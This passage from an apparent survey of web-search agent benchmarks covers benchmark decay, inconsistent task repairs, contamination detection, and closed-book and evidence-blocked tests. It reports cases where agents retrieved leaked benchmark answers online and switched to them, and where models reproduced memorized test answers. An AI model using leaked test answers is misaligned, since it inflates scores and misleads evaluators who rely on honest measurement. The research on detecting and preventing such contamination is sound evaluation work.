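Training on one design made the problem worse. Ishmam and Marino trained a text-reading model, Qwen-3 4B, only on version 1. It scored 23.0% on that version, but its score fell with each newer design, to 9.7% on version 5, where the untrained model scored 18.8%. When they trained it on versions 1 to 5 instead, it scored 31.0% on version 5 and 29.7% on version 6, which was not in its training data. Some agents may therefore lose points over time because their developers tuned them to older websites, just as developers can tune an agent to a fixed corpus.

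These models are small and scored poorly on every version, and the designs span decades of web history. One ordinary redesign might have little effect on a large current model. The text results are more relevant to search agents, which usually receive a page's words but not its appearance.

### When every user repairs the benchmark differently

When some of a benchmark's tasks stop working, anyone who uses it must decide what to do with them. Teams using WebVoyager have each made that decision on their own. The benchmark came out in 2024 with 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Booking.com, and its creators have not actively maintained it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) checked all the tasks and compared how different teams had used them.

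More than 75 tasks, about 12%, contain dates that have since passed. One is to find a hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024, which no agent can book today. Most teams moved such dates into the future, but in different ways. Agent-E's developers added eight months to each date, while many others didn't explain their method. The choice of date affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time.

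Developers also removed different numbers of tasks. The last column below shows what each score would be if the agent had failed every task its developers removed.

| Agent | Tasks used | Reported score | Score with removed tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81.4% |
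| OpenAI Operator | Unknown | 87% | Unknown |

Browser Use leads Skyvern by about three points in reported score but trails by about three if the removed tasks count as failures. The last column is too harsh, since an agent shouldn't be failed on a task that nobody could complete. But Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use's developers called impossible were only difficult. A fair score for Browser Use is probably between 81% and 89%, a range that includes the scores of three of its competitors.

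Rewriting tasks causes a similar problem. One task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating. Skyvern's developers changed this to at least 4.5 stars, which many more recipes satisfy. Their agent therefore had an easier task than agents tested on the original wording, because it no longer had to look through several pages of results.

Akkil and colleagues recommend that when a task becomes impossible, the benchmark's maintainers should remove it for everyone and recalculate all earlier scores. Recalculating requires each team to publish its result for every task, because an overall percentage doesn't show which tasks the agent solved.

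They also published their own repaired version with 535 tasks, on which OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6%, well below the 87% OpenAI had reported for the original. The repairs to dates explain at most part of this gap. The new version also replaces easy tasks with harder ones, and an agent fails if it finds the answer on a website other than the one named in the task.

### Putting the date into the question

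Question writers can prevent some decay by being explicit about time. Akkil and colleagues replaced WebVoyager's fixed dates with formulas. The Bali task now asks for a hotel stay that starts 20 days after the test and ends four days later, and a program fills in the dates just before each run. This keeps the task possible and the number of calendar clicks roughly constant. But the right answer changes each time, so a person or a judge model has to check the agent's work without a stored answer.

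For questions about the past, the writer can name a fixed date instead. One of the new tasks is to find the target for the next quarter's earnings per share in Adobe's earnings press release for the fourth quarter of 2023. Adobe may change its targets every quarter, but that release will stay the same. A date would also have protected the Booker Prize question that broke when its corpus was updated. If the question had been limited to Margaret Atwood's shortlistings by the end of 2018, five would still be correct, although an agent reading a current page would have to leave out the one from 2019.

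Tying a question to a fixed date protects its answer from becoming outdated, but the pages it relies on can still disappear, and models can still learn the answer. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks ask for well-known facts that a model could probably recall or find with one search. They removed a question about the men's 100-meter world record for this reason.

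Questions about changing facts are good for exposing agents that don't check current pages. The benchmark in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 research tasks, of which 57 explicitly depend on the current date or on changing information such as prices. Most of the AI systems tested did worse on those 57 than on the others. The human testers and OpenAI's Operator, which works directly on live websites, did about as well on them or better. Dropping every question whose answer could change therefore removes some of the best tests of live searching.

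### Who checks the questions, and how often?

Some newer benchmarks have written maintenance plans. Xue and colleagues promise that if a task in Online-Mind2Web stops working, they will replace it with one of similar difficulty, and Mind2Web 2 has much the same plan. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed plan for KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject online and then produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. In *PERSONATRAIL*, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) automated most of the checking for their 2,524 tasks, which ask an agent to use a person's browsing history.

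| Benchmark | What the maintainers check | When | What they do with a broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web 2 | The tasks, with help from users' reports | Periodically | Update it or replace it with a similar one |
| KNOWS | By hand, 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose answers came from websites | Periodically | Update or replace it, publish a new version and archive the old one |
| PersonaTrail | By program, whether recorded paths still lead to the same pages | Before each round of tests | Choose a new target or exclude it, and publish a dated version |

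Neither of the first two plans specifies how often to check, and the EverydayBench results suggest that even monthly checks could be too infrequent for prices. Archiving old versions, as Gill and colleagues do, lets readers see which tasks a published score was based on, but nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions because the agent would still be using today's web.

Gill and colleagues decided against giving agents stored pages, arguing that a limited set would remove much of the difficulty of finding information. They also rejected the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of websites, because it limits how fast agents can send requests and often has broken copies of smaller sites.

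Mind2Web 2 stores pages for the grader instead of the agent. Before grading begins, a program saves every page the agent cited. The agent still searches the live web, but a second grading a month later would use the same evidence as the first. This would prevent the kind of decline that Huang and colleagues measured.

Graders also need a rule for pages that have disappeared. These rules differ between benchmarks, so losing a page can lower an agent's score under one rule and raise it under another. In Mind2Web 2, a judge that cannot open the cited page must treat the claim as unsupported. In EverydayBench, the claim counts as unverified, which may or may not lose the agent points. In KNOWS, a step can pass without a real check if its source is unreachable or the reference data are missing, though this happened in only 10 of 2,508 steps in one agent's results.

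PersonaTrail's automatic check has two stages. First, a program repeats the recorded clicks for a task, and the task stays in the benchmark if at least three recordings still end at the right page. If fewer than three do, a language model receives the full details of the target and tries to reach it by another route. This makes it practical to check thousands of tasks frequently. But a recording can still lead to the right address after the content there has changed. The second stage also keeps the tasks that a particular model can complete, much as BrowseComp-Plus kept the questions for which o3 could find evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models they test, as a possible checker.

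Replacing tasks by hand is slow. Gill and colleagues estimate that each KNOWS task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, so replacing a fifth of the benchmark would take roughly 200 to 400 hours. Mind2Web 2's 130 tasks took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours each.

Making a replacement equally difficult is also hard. Xue and colleagues grade difficulty by the number of steps a person needs: up to five for easy, six to ten for medium, and eleven or more for hard. A new task can match the old one on this measure and still be harder for a model, because the old task and the facts behind it have been online for years.

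## Have the test questions leaked into training data or onto the web?

The longer a benchmark has been public, the more copies of its questions and answers appear online. People upload the data set under another name, quote sample questions in papers and post logs of their test runs. These copies can cause training contamination or search-time contamination. In the doctoral dissertation *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, Dammu (2026) audits older question sets for both by looking for test items in C4, a public collection of web text made for training language models, and in the results of a search engine.

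Leaks into training data are harder to study than leaks during a search. A tester can read the pages the agent opened, but AI companies rarely publish what their models trained on.

### Searching the training data for the test

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark questions, as Anthropic describes doing in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, a program listed every run of 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) and removed documents with more than 40% overlap. Staff then searched the remaining data for fragments of questions and answers.

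Small edits can defeat such a filter. A question of 100 tokens contains 81 overlapping runs of 20 tokens. If someone changes three tokens, spaced evenly through the question, only 21 of those runs (26%) still match, so the copy would stay under a 40% limit.

Anthropic found that some test material had remained in its training data. One question from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, asks for the sum of two numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out the numbers as 27,903 and 32,768, which add up to 60,671, but answered 237. That answer is correct even though the working was wrong, so the model had probably memorized it. Anthropic investigated and found that the data still contained rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models.

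Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find those files and filter them out of training data. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce one of these strings. Their training data therefore included at least one document containing it. But people also put the string in blog posts about AI testing, so the models may not have seen any test questions.

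According to the post, Google filters out benchmark text and ignores markers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this method as stronger because it can also catch copies without a marker. Anthropic does filter by marker, and it isn't known how this one got through.

A model that can't reproduce the marker may still have trained on the test. In *Search-Time Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found online copies of two benchmarks with the marker removed.

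### Looking for traces in the model

Outsiders can't search a company's training data, so they look for signs of it in the model. Membership inference methods estimate whether a model trained on a particular text, usually from the probability the model gives each word. On average, a model gives higher probabilities to text it trained on. One simple test averages the probabilities of all the words, while another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely ones.

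CoDeC is a related test that gives one score for a whole benchmark. For each question x, the tester calculates L(x), the average log-probability of its words. The tester then puts another question from the same benchmark, c, in front of it and calculates the average again, as L(x | c):

Δ(x) = L(x | c) − L(x)

Contamination score = share of questions for which Δ(x) < 0

An example in the same style normally helps a model predict the next question, which makes Δ positive. If the model has already learned the benchmark, the example helps little and may make the prediction worse. If Δ is negative for 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 0.85. CoDeC's developers treat a score above 0.8 as strong contamination and a score below 0.6 as none.

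*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods, mostly on models whose training data are known. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were right.

The most successful method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with a second set that was certainly not in the model's training data. When both sets came from the same source, it was correct in 28 of 32 checks. CoDeC classified the questions as training data in all 32 checks and was correct in 16.

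The methods did worse on OLMo 2, an open model. Its developers had trained it on the practice questions of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three sets of practice questions as training data. It was right in 12 of 18 checks and CoDeC in nine, while answering "not trained" every time would have been right in 15. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that LLM Dataset Inference mistook a difference in difficulty or style between the practice and test questions for a sign of training. The method would be hard to use on BrowseComp, which has no second set of questions.

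Differences in date cause the same error. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, used Min-K% to compare two groups of Wikipedia articles, one older and one from after 2023. The model had trained on neither group, but Min-K% still separated them, so it was detecting when the text was written, not whether the model had trained on it. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple classifiers that work without using the model. These classifiers did better than the real membership inference tests on the data sets that researchers use to evaluate such tests.

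It is unclear whether a better test could solve this. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can measure a test's false-alarm rate without a fair sample of texts that could have been in the training data but were not. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a document leaves only a faint trace for a test to detect if the model sees it once among an enormous number of others.

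### Leaks that later training hides

Detection is even harder for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. They then tried to detect which half they had used.

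They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen leaked question than to an unleaked one. Random guessing would get 50%. With a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the leak raised the average benchmark score from 38.4% to 47.2%, and a simple test based on word probabilities detected it with an AUROC of about 75%.

The researchers then briefly trained the model on clean questions using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to improve reasoning. The detector's AUROC fell to 61%, and with more of this training it approached 50%. But the model still benefited from the leak, scoring 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same reinforcement learning without the leak.

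When Wang, Li and colleagues instead leaked the questions at the end of training, into models that could already reason well, almost every detector performed close to chance. One of these models still gained nearly 12 points. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the largest commercial models. But developers routinely use reinforcement learning on those too, so a result that shows no leak is hard to trust.

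### Completion quizzes and comparisons over time

A completion quiz needs only the model's written answers. The tester gives the model the first half of a question and asks for the rest. If the model completes the lighthouse question word for word, including its unusual mix of seabirds and football, the model has almost certainly seen the question before.

If the model can't recite the question, we learn much less. It may still remember the answer, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce documents. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, the most similar tests, which judge a model by the text it generates, also performed close to chance when the leak came at the end of training.

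Another check compares a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cut-off. A sharp drop after the cut-off suggests that the older questions had leaked. But the newer questions may be harder, or about facts that were not in its training data. Min-K% had the same problem with old and new Wikipedia articles.

BrowseComp's questions were all released at once, so a tester can't split them by date. Comparing models with earlier and later training cut-offs doesn't help much either, because the later models are usually also better at searching and reasoning.

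### Why a clean result doesn't show that a model lacks the facts

Even if every check correctly finds no leak, the model may still know the answer from other text in its training data. *LastingBench* (2025) points out that text matching misses memorized knowledge that has no direct overlap with the question. Membership inference has the same limit because it tests for the question's wording, not the facts behind it.

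This matters especially for search benchmarks, because a filter that removed every copy of BrowseComp would still leave its supporting pages in the training data. The direct check is to measure how often a model answers correctly without searching, as *LiveBrowseComp* did.

A clean result can also go out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing methods, notes that a detector can find only past contamination, so the check has to be repeated for the next model. It recommends recording the time between a benchmark's release and the model's training cut-off.

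### What happened when Perplexity's agents found the answers

Han and colleagues studied leaks during the search itself. In mid-2025 they tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions on many subjects, SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers counted a question as affected if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data.

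| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of HLE and switched to it. The true leak rates may be higher than these, because the check only looked for web addresses containing "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, and missed copies on other sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's previews.

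To measure the effect, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the effect on the overall HLE score is only about half a point (3.4% of 15). The estimate is also based on a change of roughly a dozen answers per agent, since each agent had 80 to 86 affected HLE questions. But the top scores on HLE can be close. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

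They also ran each full benchmark with different limits on the agents' searches:

- **No search:** scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell sharply. With search, Sonar Deep Research did about three times as well on HLE and more than twice as well on SimpleQA.
- **Hugging Face blocked:** scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell slightly, so most of the benefit of searching came from other sites.
- **Only pages from before the benchmark's release:** scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with open search but well above those without search.

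GPQA scores hardly changed in any of these conditions, so the agents probably needed little from the web to answer its questions.

The drop with the date limit could mean that agents had been using copies and discussions of the tests posted after release. But the limit also excluded useful new pages unrelated to the benchmarks, and it may have missed pages without a recorded date. We can conclude only that Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks.

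### Three grades of leak

An agent can retrieve a page about a benchmark without finding an answer, so *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides leaks into three grades and uses a different detector for each.

| Grade | What the agent finds | How the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to a benchmark or exam site | Matches the address against a list of patterns |
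| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Measures the longest stretch of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model, reads the page and decides |

People checked only the third detector. On a sample from Medbullets, a set of practice questions for medical exams, every answer leak it reported was real, and it found 83% of the leaks that people had identified. On MedQA, another medical exam benchmark, about 95% of its reports were correct. The first detector is probably much less precise, because its patterns include common words such as "test" and "question", so it could flag an ordinary page about a blood test.

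Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, on six medical benchmarks. The table shows how often it found an explicit answer and how well it did on those questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy when found | Accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.9% |
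| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, accounts for more than four-fifths of the cases. Exam-preparation sites copy such questions widely.

The paper reports that the agent is over 95% accurate once it has retrieved the answer, regardless of difficulty. This is roughly true for the six benchmarks combined, where accuracy is 94%, but on MedXpertQA it is only 74%. One possible reason is that websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, which at first misled the agent in some cases.

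The paper also reports that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on the HLE questions. This figure seems to be the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions without a detected leak. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most two points. The other two points may reflect easier questions, chance, or leaks that the detector missed.

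### Why blocking the source gives better evidence

Wang, Zhang and colleagues state that the 4% estimate assumes affected and unaffected questions are equally hard. Their results give reason to doubt this. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% when it encountered no benchmark-related address and 86.1% when it did. On MedQA, it scored 92.8% and 88.0%. A plausible explanation is that an agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across an exam site. The leaks themselves are unlikely to have lowered its scores.

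The bias can also go the other way. If people copy and discuss easy questions most often, the leaked questions will be easier than the rest, and the leak will seem to raise scores more than it does. A tester who sees only the difference in scores between the two groups can't tell which bias is present.

Blocking the source avoids this problem because researchers can compare results on the same questions with and without access to it. In Han and colleagues' GPQA results, accuracy was no higher on affected questions than on unaffected ones, so the leaks appeared to make no difference. But Sonar Deep Research did worse on the affected questions when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, which showed that the leaks had helped it.

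The drop in accuracy after blocking can understate the effect of the leaks, because an agent may find the same answer on another site. Results also vary from one run to the next, so a tester should repeat the unblocked run to see how much of the change is chance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared the agent's provisional answers within each run, just before and just after it found a leak. On MedMCQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% in a single step. This comparison avoids mixing different questions, but it exaggerates the leak's benefit. They counted an agent as wrong if it had not yet answered, and some of those agents would have reached the right answer later without the leak.

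A high leak rate doesn't always mean an inflated score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. The same leak rate could have made the score meaningless on a benchmark where the model did poorly without search.

### Leaks on BrowseComp

HLE, GPQA and the medical exams mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so these leak rates may not apply to search benchmarks such as BrowseComp. Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by less than one point each after tracing some answers to benchmark materials. Corrections this small can change the ranking only of models whose scores are less than a point apart.

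### How well do the defenses work?

The usual defense is a blocklist, a list of websites that the agent may not search or open. A blocklist takes little effort and works well against known copies, but new copies keep appearing. A long blocklist also removes useful pages. GitHub, for example, hosts copies of benchmarks along with much ordinary technical information. Han and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, so that later checks can catch what earlier ones miss.

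Anthropic used this approach when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE. The company blocked a list of sites, and another Claude model then read the record of every run and flagged possible leaks. Staff reviewed the flagged cases and scored the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. An improved detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Outsiders can't tell how many cases both detectors missed.

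Benchmark owners can also gate their data, so that people must request access before downloading it. HLE and GPQA were both gated on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found leaks from people who had obtained the data and uploaded it again without the gate. They asked for some of these copies to be taken down or gated, but anyone who has the data can still upload another.

Keeping the answers private is safer because there is no official answer key to copy. The owner publishes only the questions and grades developers' answers. But someone can still solve the questions and post the solutions. Private answers also make it harder for outsiders to notice that a reference answer is wrong or out of date, which is a serious drawback when the facts can change.

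A fixed corpus prevents leaks from the live web if its builders have removed any copies of the test. Restricting an agent to specialist sources is not enough to prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which searches selected collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions, but its leak rate was at least 65% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles that also contain the answers.

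Finally, testers can publish full logs of their agents' searches so that other researchers can look for leaks the original check missed. Han and colleagues published theirs, as did Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of web addresses, which makes this kind of audit much harder.

But the logs contain the test questions and often the answers, so publishing them creates another copy for agents to find. Anthropic recommends adding marker strings to published model responses as well as to the tests. The markers would help developers keep the logs out of training data, but they wouldn't stop a search agent from opening them.

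## How much of the score survives when search or evidence is taken away?

Researchers can get a better idea of how much a model already knows about a benchmark's subject matter by changing one part of the test and rerunning the same questions. A check for leaks can't show this. The table lists four such changes.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Removes all search tools | What the model can answer from memory, inference and guesswork |
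| Evidence-blocked search | Deletes the supporting pages but leaves search working | How the agent answers when it can't find support |
| Oracle | Gives the model all the supporting pages at the start | Reading and reasoning, without the work of finding pages |
| Altered fact | Changes a fact in the supporting pages | Whether the model follows the page or its memory |

The first two are the core of a pilot study that *LiveBrowseComp* ran before building its own benchmark. The researchers concluded that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search mainly to confirm it, which they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. Their numbers are large, but some have other plausible explanations.

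### Answering without search

The pilot study ran six models without tools on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE and GAIA. Over the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, which Kimi K2.6 scored on BrowseComp-ZH. The highest score on BrowseComp itself was MiniMax M2.5's 44.5%.

HLE mainly tests expert knowledge, so high scores without search are not surprising. Search added only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6. The BrowseComp result matters more, because the benchmark's makers had checked that the ChatGPT of early 2025 could not solve the questions.

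A correct closed-book answer doesn't prove that the model memorized it. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) asked models without internet access which US agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock in September 2025. GPT-5.2 and several others correctly answered the CIA, apparently inferring this from the agency's long record of covert operations abroad. The name of an obscure lighthouse keeper is harder to infer, but a model may still know enough to narrow the candidates and guess.

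### How much does search add?

*REDSearcher* (2026), which describes the agent software that the pilot study used, proposes the gap between scores with and without tools as a better sign of search ability than the final score. If S is the score with tools and C is the closed-book score, both in percent, then:

Search gain = S − C

Share of the remainder gained = (S − C) / (100 − C)

The second formula gives the shares mentioned earlier for BrowseComp: 51% for MiniMax M2.5 (28.5 of 55.5 points) and 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (49.4 of 79.6).

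We can read these percentages as the share of unknown questions that each model solved by searching, but only if every question it knew beforehand stays correct when it has tools. Suppose instead that it keeps only a fraction r of those answers. The share of unknown questions solved is then (S − rC) / (100 − C), which gives:

| Known answers kept (r) | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
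| 100% | 51% | 62% |
| 90% | 59% | 65% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |

If both models lost a fifth of the answers they knew, the difference between them would disappear.

A model that can answer a question without search may still get it wrong with search. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran two small open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, as search agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. When the conversation already contained the correct answer as a tentative guess, Qwen3.5 ended with the right answer in only 46% of runs and Nemotron in 34%, compared with 29% and 13% without a hint. A guess in the conversation isn't the same as knowledge in the weights, and the scoring was strict about format, so these rates may not apply to larger models. The direct check is to compare results on each question with and without search, and count how many correct closed-book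 answers stay correct with search.

The gain also depends on how the closed-book test was set up. For the closed-book questions, the pilot study turned off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's thinking, the reasoning it writes before answering. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2, with and without thinking, and gave it no internet access in either case. Thinking raised its score from 55.3% to 61.0% on FreshQA and from 27.6% to 31.5% on SealQA-Hard, two sets of questions about changing facts. On their own news questions, thinking lowered its score from 12.0% to 10.0%. If thinking had added six points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's closed-book score, its search gain would fall to about 43 points, or 59% of the remainder, which is still ahead of MiniMax M2.5.

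Both scores must also come from the same number of tries. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) compared one try with search against k tries without it on six older question sets. As k grew, the models without search often matched or beat the ones with search, simply because they had more chances. The pilot study avoids this problem by allowing four tries in both conditions.

Even a well-measured gain depends on more than search skill. It includes any answers the agent copied from leaked test pages, and it shrinks when the agent mishandles its tools. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, used the wrong format for its search or browsing requests in 44% of the samples Zhang and colleagues tested.

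### Searching after the evidence is gone

The pilot study ran the evidence-blocked test on BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed corpus with labeled evidence. The researchers deleted every document labeled as evidence or gold from the index and left the irrelevant pages and hard negatives. Agents could still search as usual.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Evidence-blocked pass@4 | Blocked as a share of closed-book |
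|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 35% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 31% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 24% |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't find the evidence than with no search tool at all. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that the failed searches led agents to abandon answers they already had. It argues that a robust agent should discount useless results and keep a plausible answer.

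The result rules out the idea that agents score highly just by recalling the answers and searching as a formality, since deleting the pages would then have made little difference. Something about the blocked runs stopped the agents from giving answers they could produce without tools. The cause is uncertain because the two conditions differed in more than access to search.

### Guessing or declining to answer

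Under the closed-book instructions, models had to commit to the candidate that fit the most clues and make their best guess when uncertain. Under the default search instructions, they had to cross-check several credible sources, avoid unsupported speculation and answer once they had collected enough information. An agent that followed the search instructions in a corpus without evidence might well decline to name anyone, and the judge would mark that wrong. The two Kimi models, which had the lowest blocked scores, used a different search prompt.

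Whether an agent should decline depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, use a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering is better than declining when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

BrowseComp doesn't penalize wrong answers (λ = 0), so the agent should always guess. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (λ = 1), the agent should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Most models in the pilot study got a quarter or fewer of the questions right in four closed-book tries, so with λ = 1 they should usually have declined to answer.

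Pass@4 makes the effect of declining to answer look larger than average accuracy does. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of guessing the correct answer to a question on each independent try. Its pass@4 for that question is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If failed searches make it decline to answer three times out of four, its chance per try falls to 6.25% and its pass@4 to 23%. That is a drop of 19 points in average accuracy and 46 points in pass@4. The pilot study reports its blocked results only as pass@4.

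To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the search results, the researchers would need to run the two missing combinations:

| | Best-guess instructions | Evidence-first instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The pilot's closed-book test | Missing |
| Evidence-blocked search | The pilot's blocked test lacks this | The pilot's blocked test |

If agents with blocked search were told to give their best guess, a score near 26% would mean the instructions explain the fall, while a score still near 6% would mean the search itself is the cause.

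Pagadala and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this control. They asked four open models the BrowseComp-Plus questions without any documents and kept the questions each model got wrong. They then gave the models passages directly, with no search tool. Some passages were on the topic but did not contain the answer, some came from part of the evidence, and some included the answer. The table shows how often each model said it could not answer.

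| Model | No passages | Off-target passages | Partial evidence | Passages with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of these runs also included a wrong suggestion in the conversation, which changed how often some models declined to answer. But Gemma declined even more often without one, on 383 of about 540 questions (71%). It had given a definite answer to all of those questions when it had no passages to read.

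Off-target text can therefore make some models much more cautious, though Nemotron almost never declined to answer. The caution was useful in this experiment because all the earlier answers were wrong, but in the pilot study it would also have suppressed correct answers. We can't tell how many, because this experiment excluded the questions that models first got right, and the pilot study tested other models.

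Training can also remove this caution. In experiments by Yang, Zeng and Li, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, declined 47% of questions after the researchers deleted the evidence. They then trained it to search using a common method that rewards only exact matches with the reference answer. Within 100 training steps, the share it declined fell to between 3% and 14%. In a blocked corpus, an agent trained this way would mostly give wrong answers instead of declining. Counting the declined answers, wrong answers and unfinished runs in the pilot's logs would show which happened.

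### A corpus full of distractors

After the deletion, the best matches for every query were pages that looked relevant but did not support the answer. Unlike the closed-book models, the blocked agents therefore searched without finding support and read misleading material.

Misleading pages can lead agents to wrong answers even when the true page is still available. Yang, Zeng and Li left the true page in a Wikipedia corpus and added paraphrased pages that all stated the same false answer. Adding one such page changed 29% to 48% of the answers that agents had previously got right, and adding eight changed 58% to 73%. They examined three agents more closely with eight false pages. These agents accepted the false answer in 25% to 34% of runs that retrieved the true page, and in 70% to 85% of runs that missed it. Most hard negatives don't state a false answer this plainly, so they probably mislead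 agents less.

A tester could separate the two problems by running three versions of blocked search, in which the tool returns no results, random unrelated pages, or the hard negatives. If only the hard negatives lower the score, the misleading pages caused the drop. If all three versions lower it by a similar amount, the likely cause is the lack of supporting evidence or the way the agent responds to that lack.

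Some useful pages in BrowseComp-Plus have no label, so a few may have survived the deletion and made the blocked scores slightly too high. Yang, Zeng and Li used a stricter method, repeatedly searching their corpus with the question, the answer and the deleted passage until no remaining passage gave the answer.

### Where do the queries come from?

The pilot study also classified each query on BrowseComp-Plus by where its key information first appeared. The researchers called a query model-originated if that was the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it was the search results. For every model tested, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

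The researchers see this as evidence that agents search from memory, but a good human searcher also starts with hypotheses. Someone working on the lighthouse question might reason that a keeper who wrote about seabirds probably worked on a remote island, and search for island lighthouses that closed before 1970. The searcher would have come up with the island idea without knowing the keeper's name.

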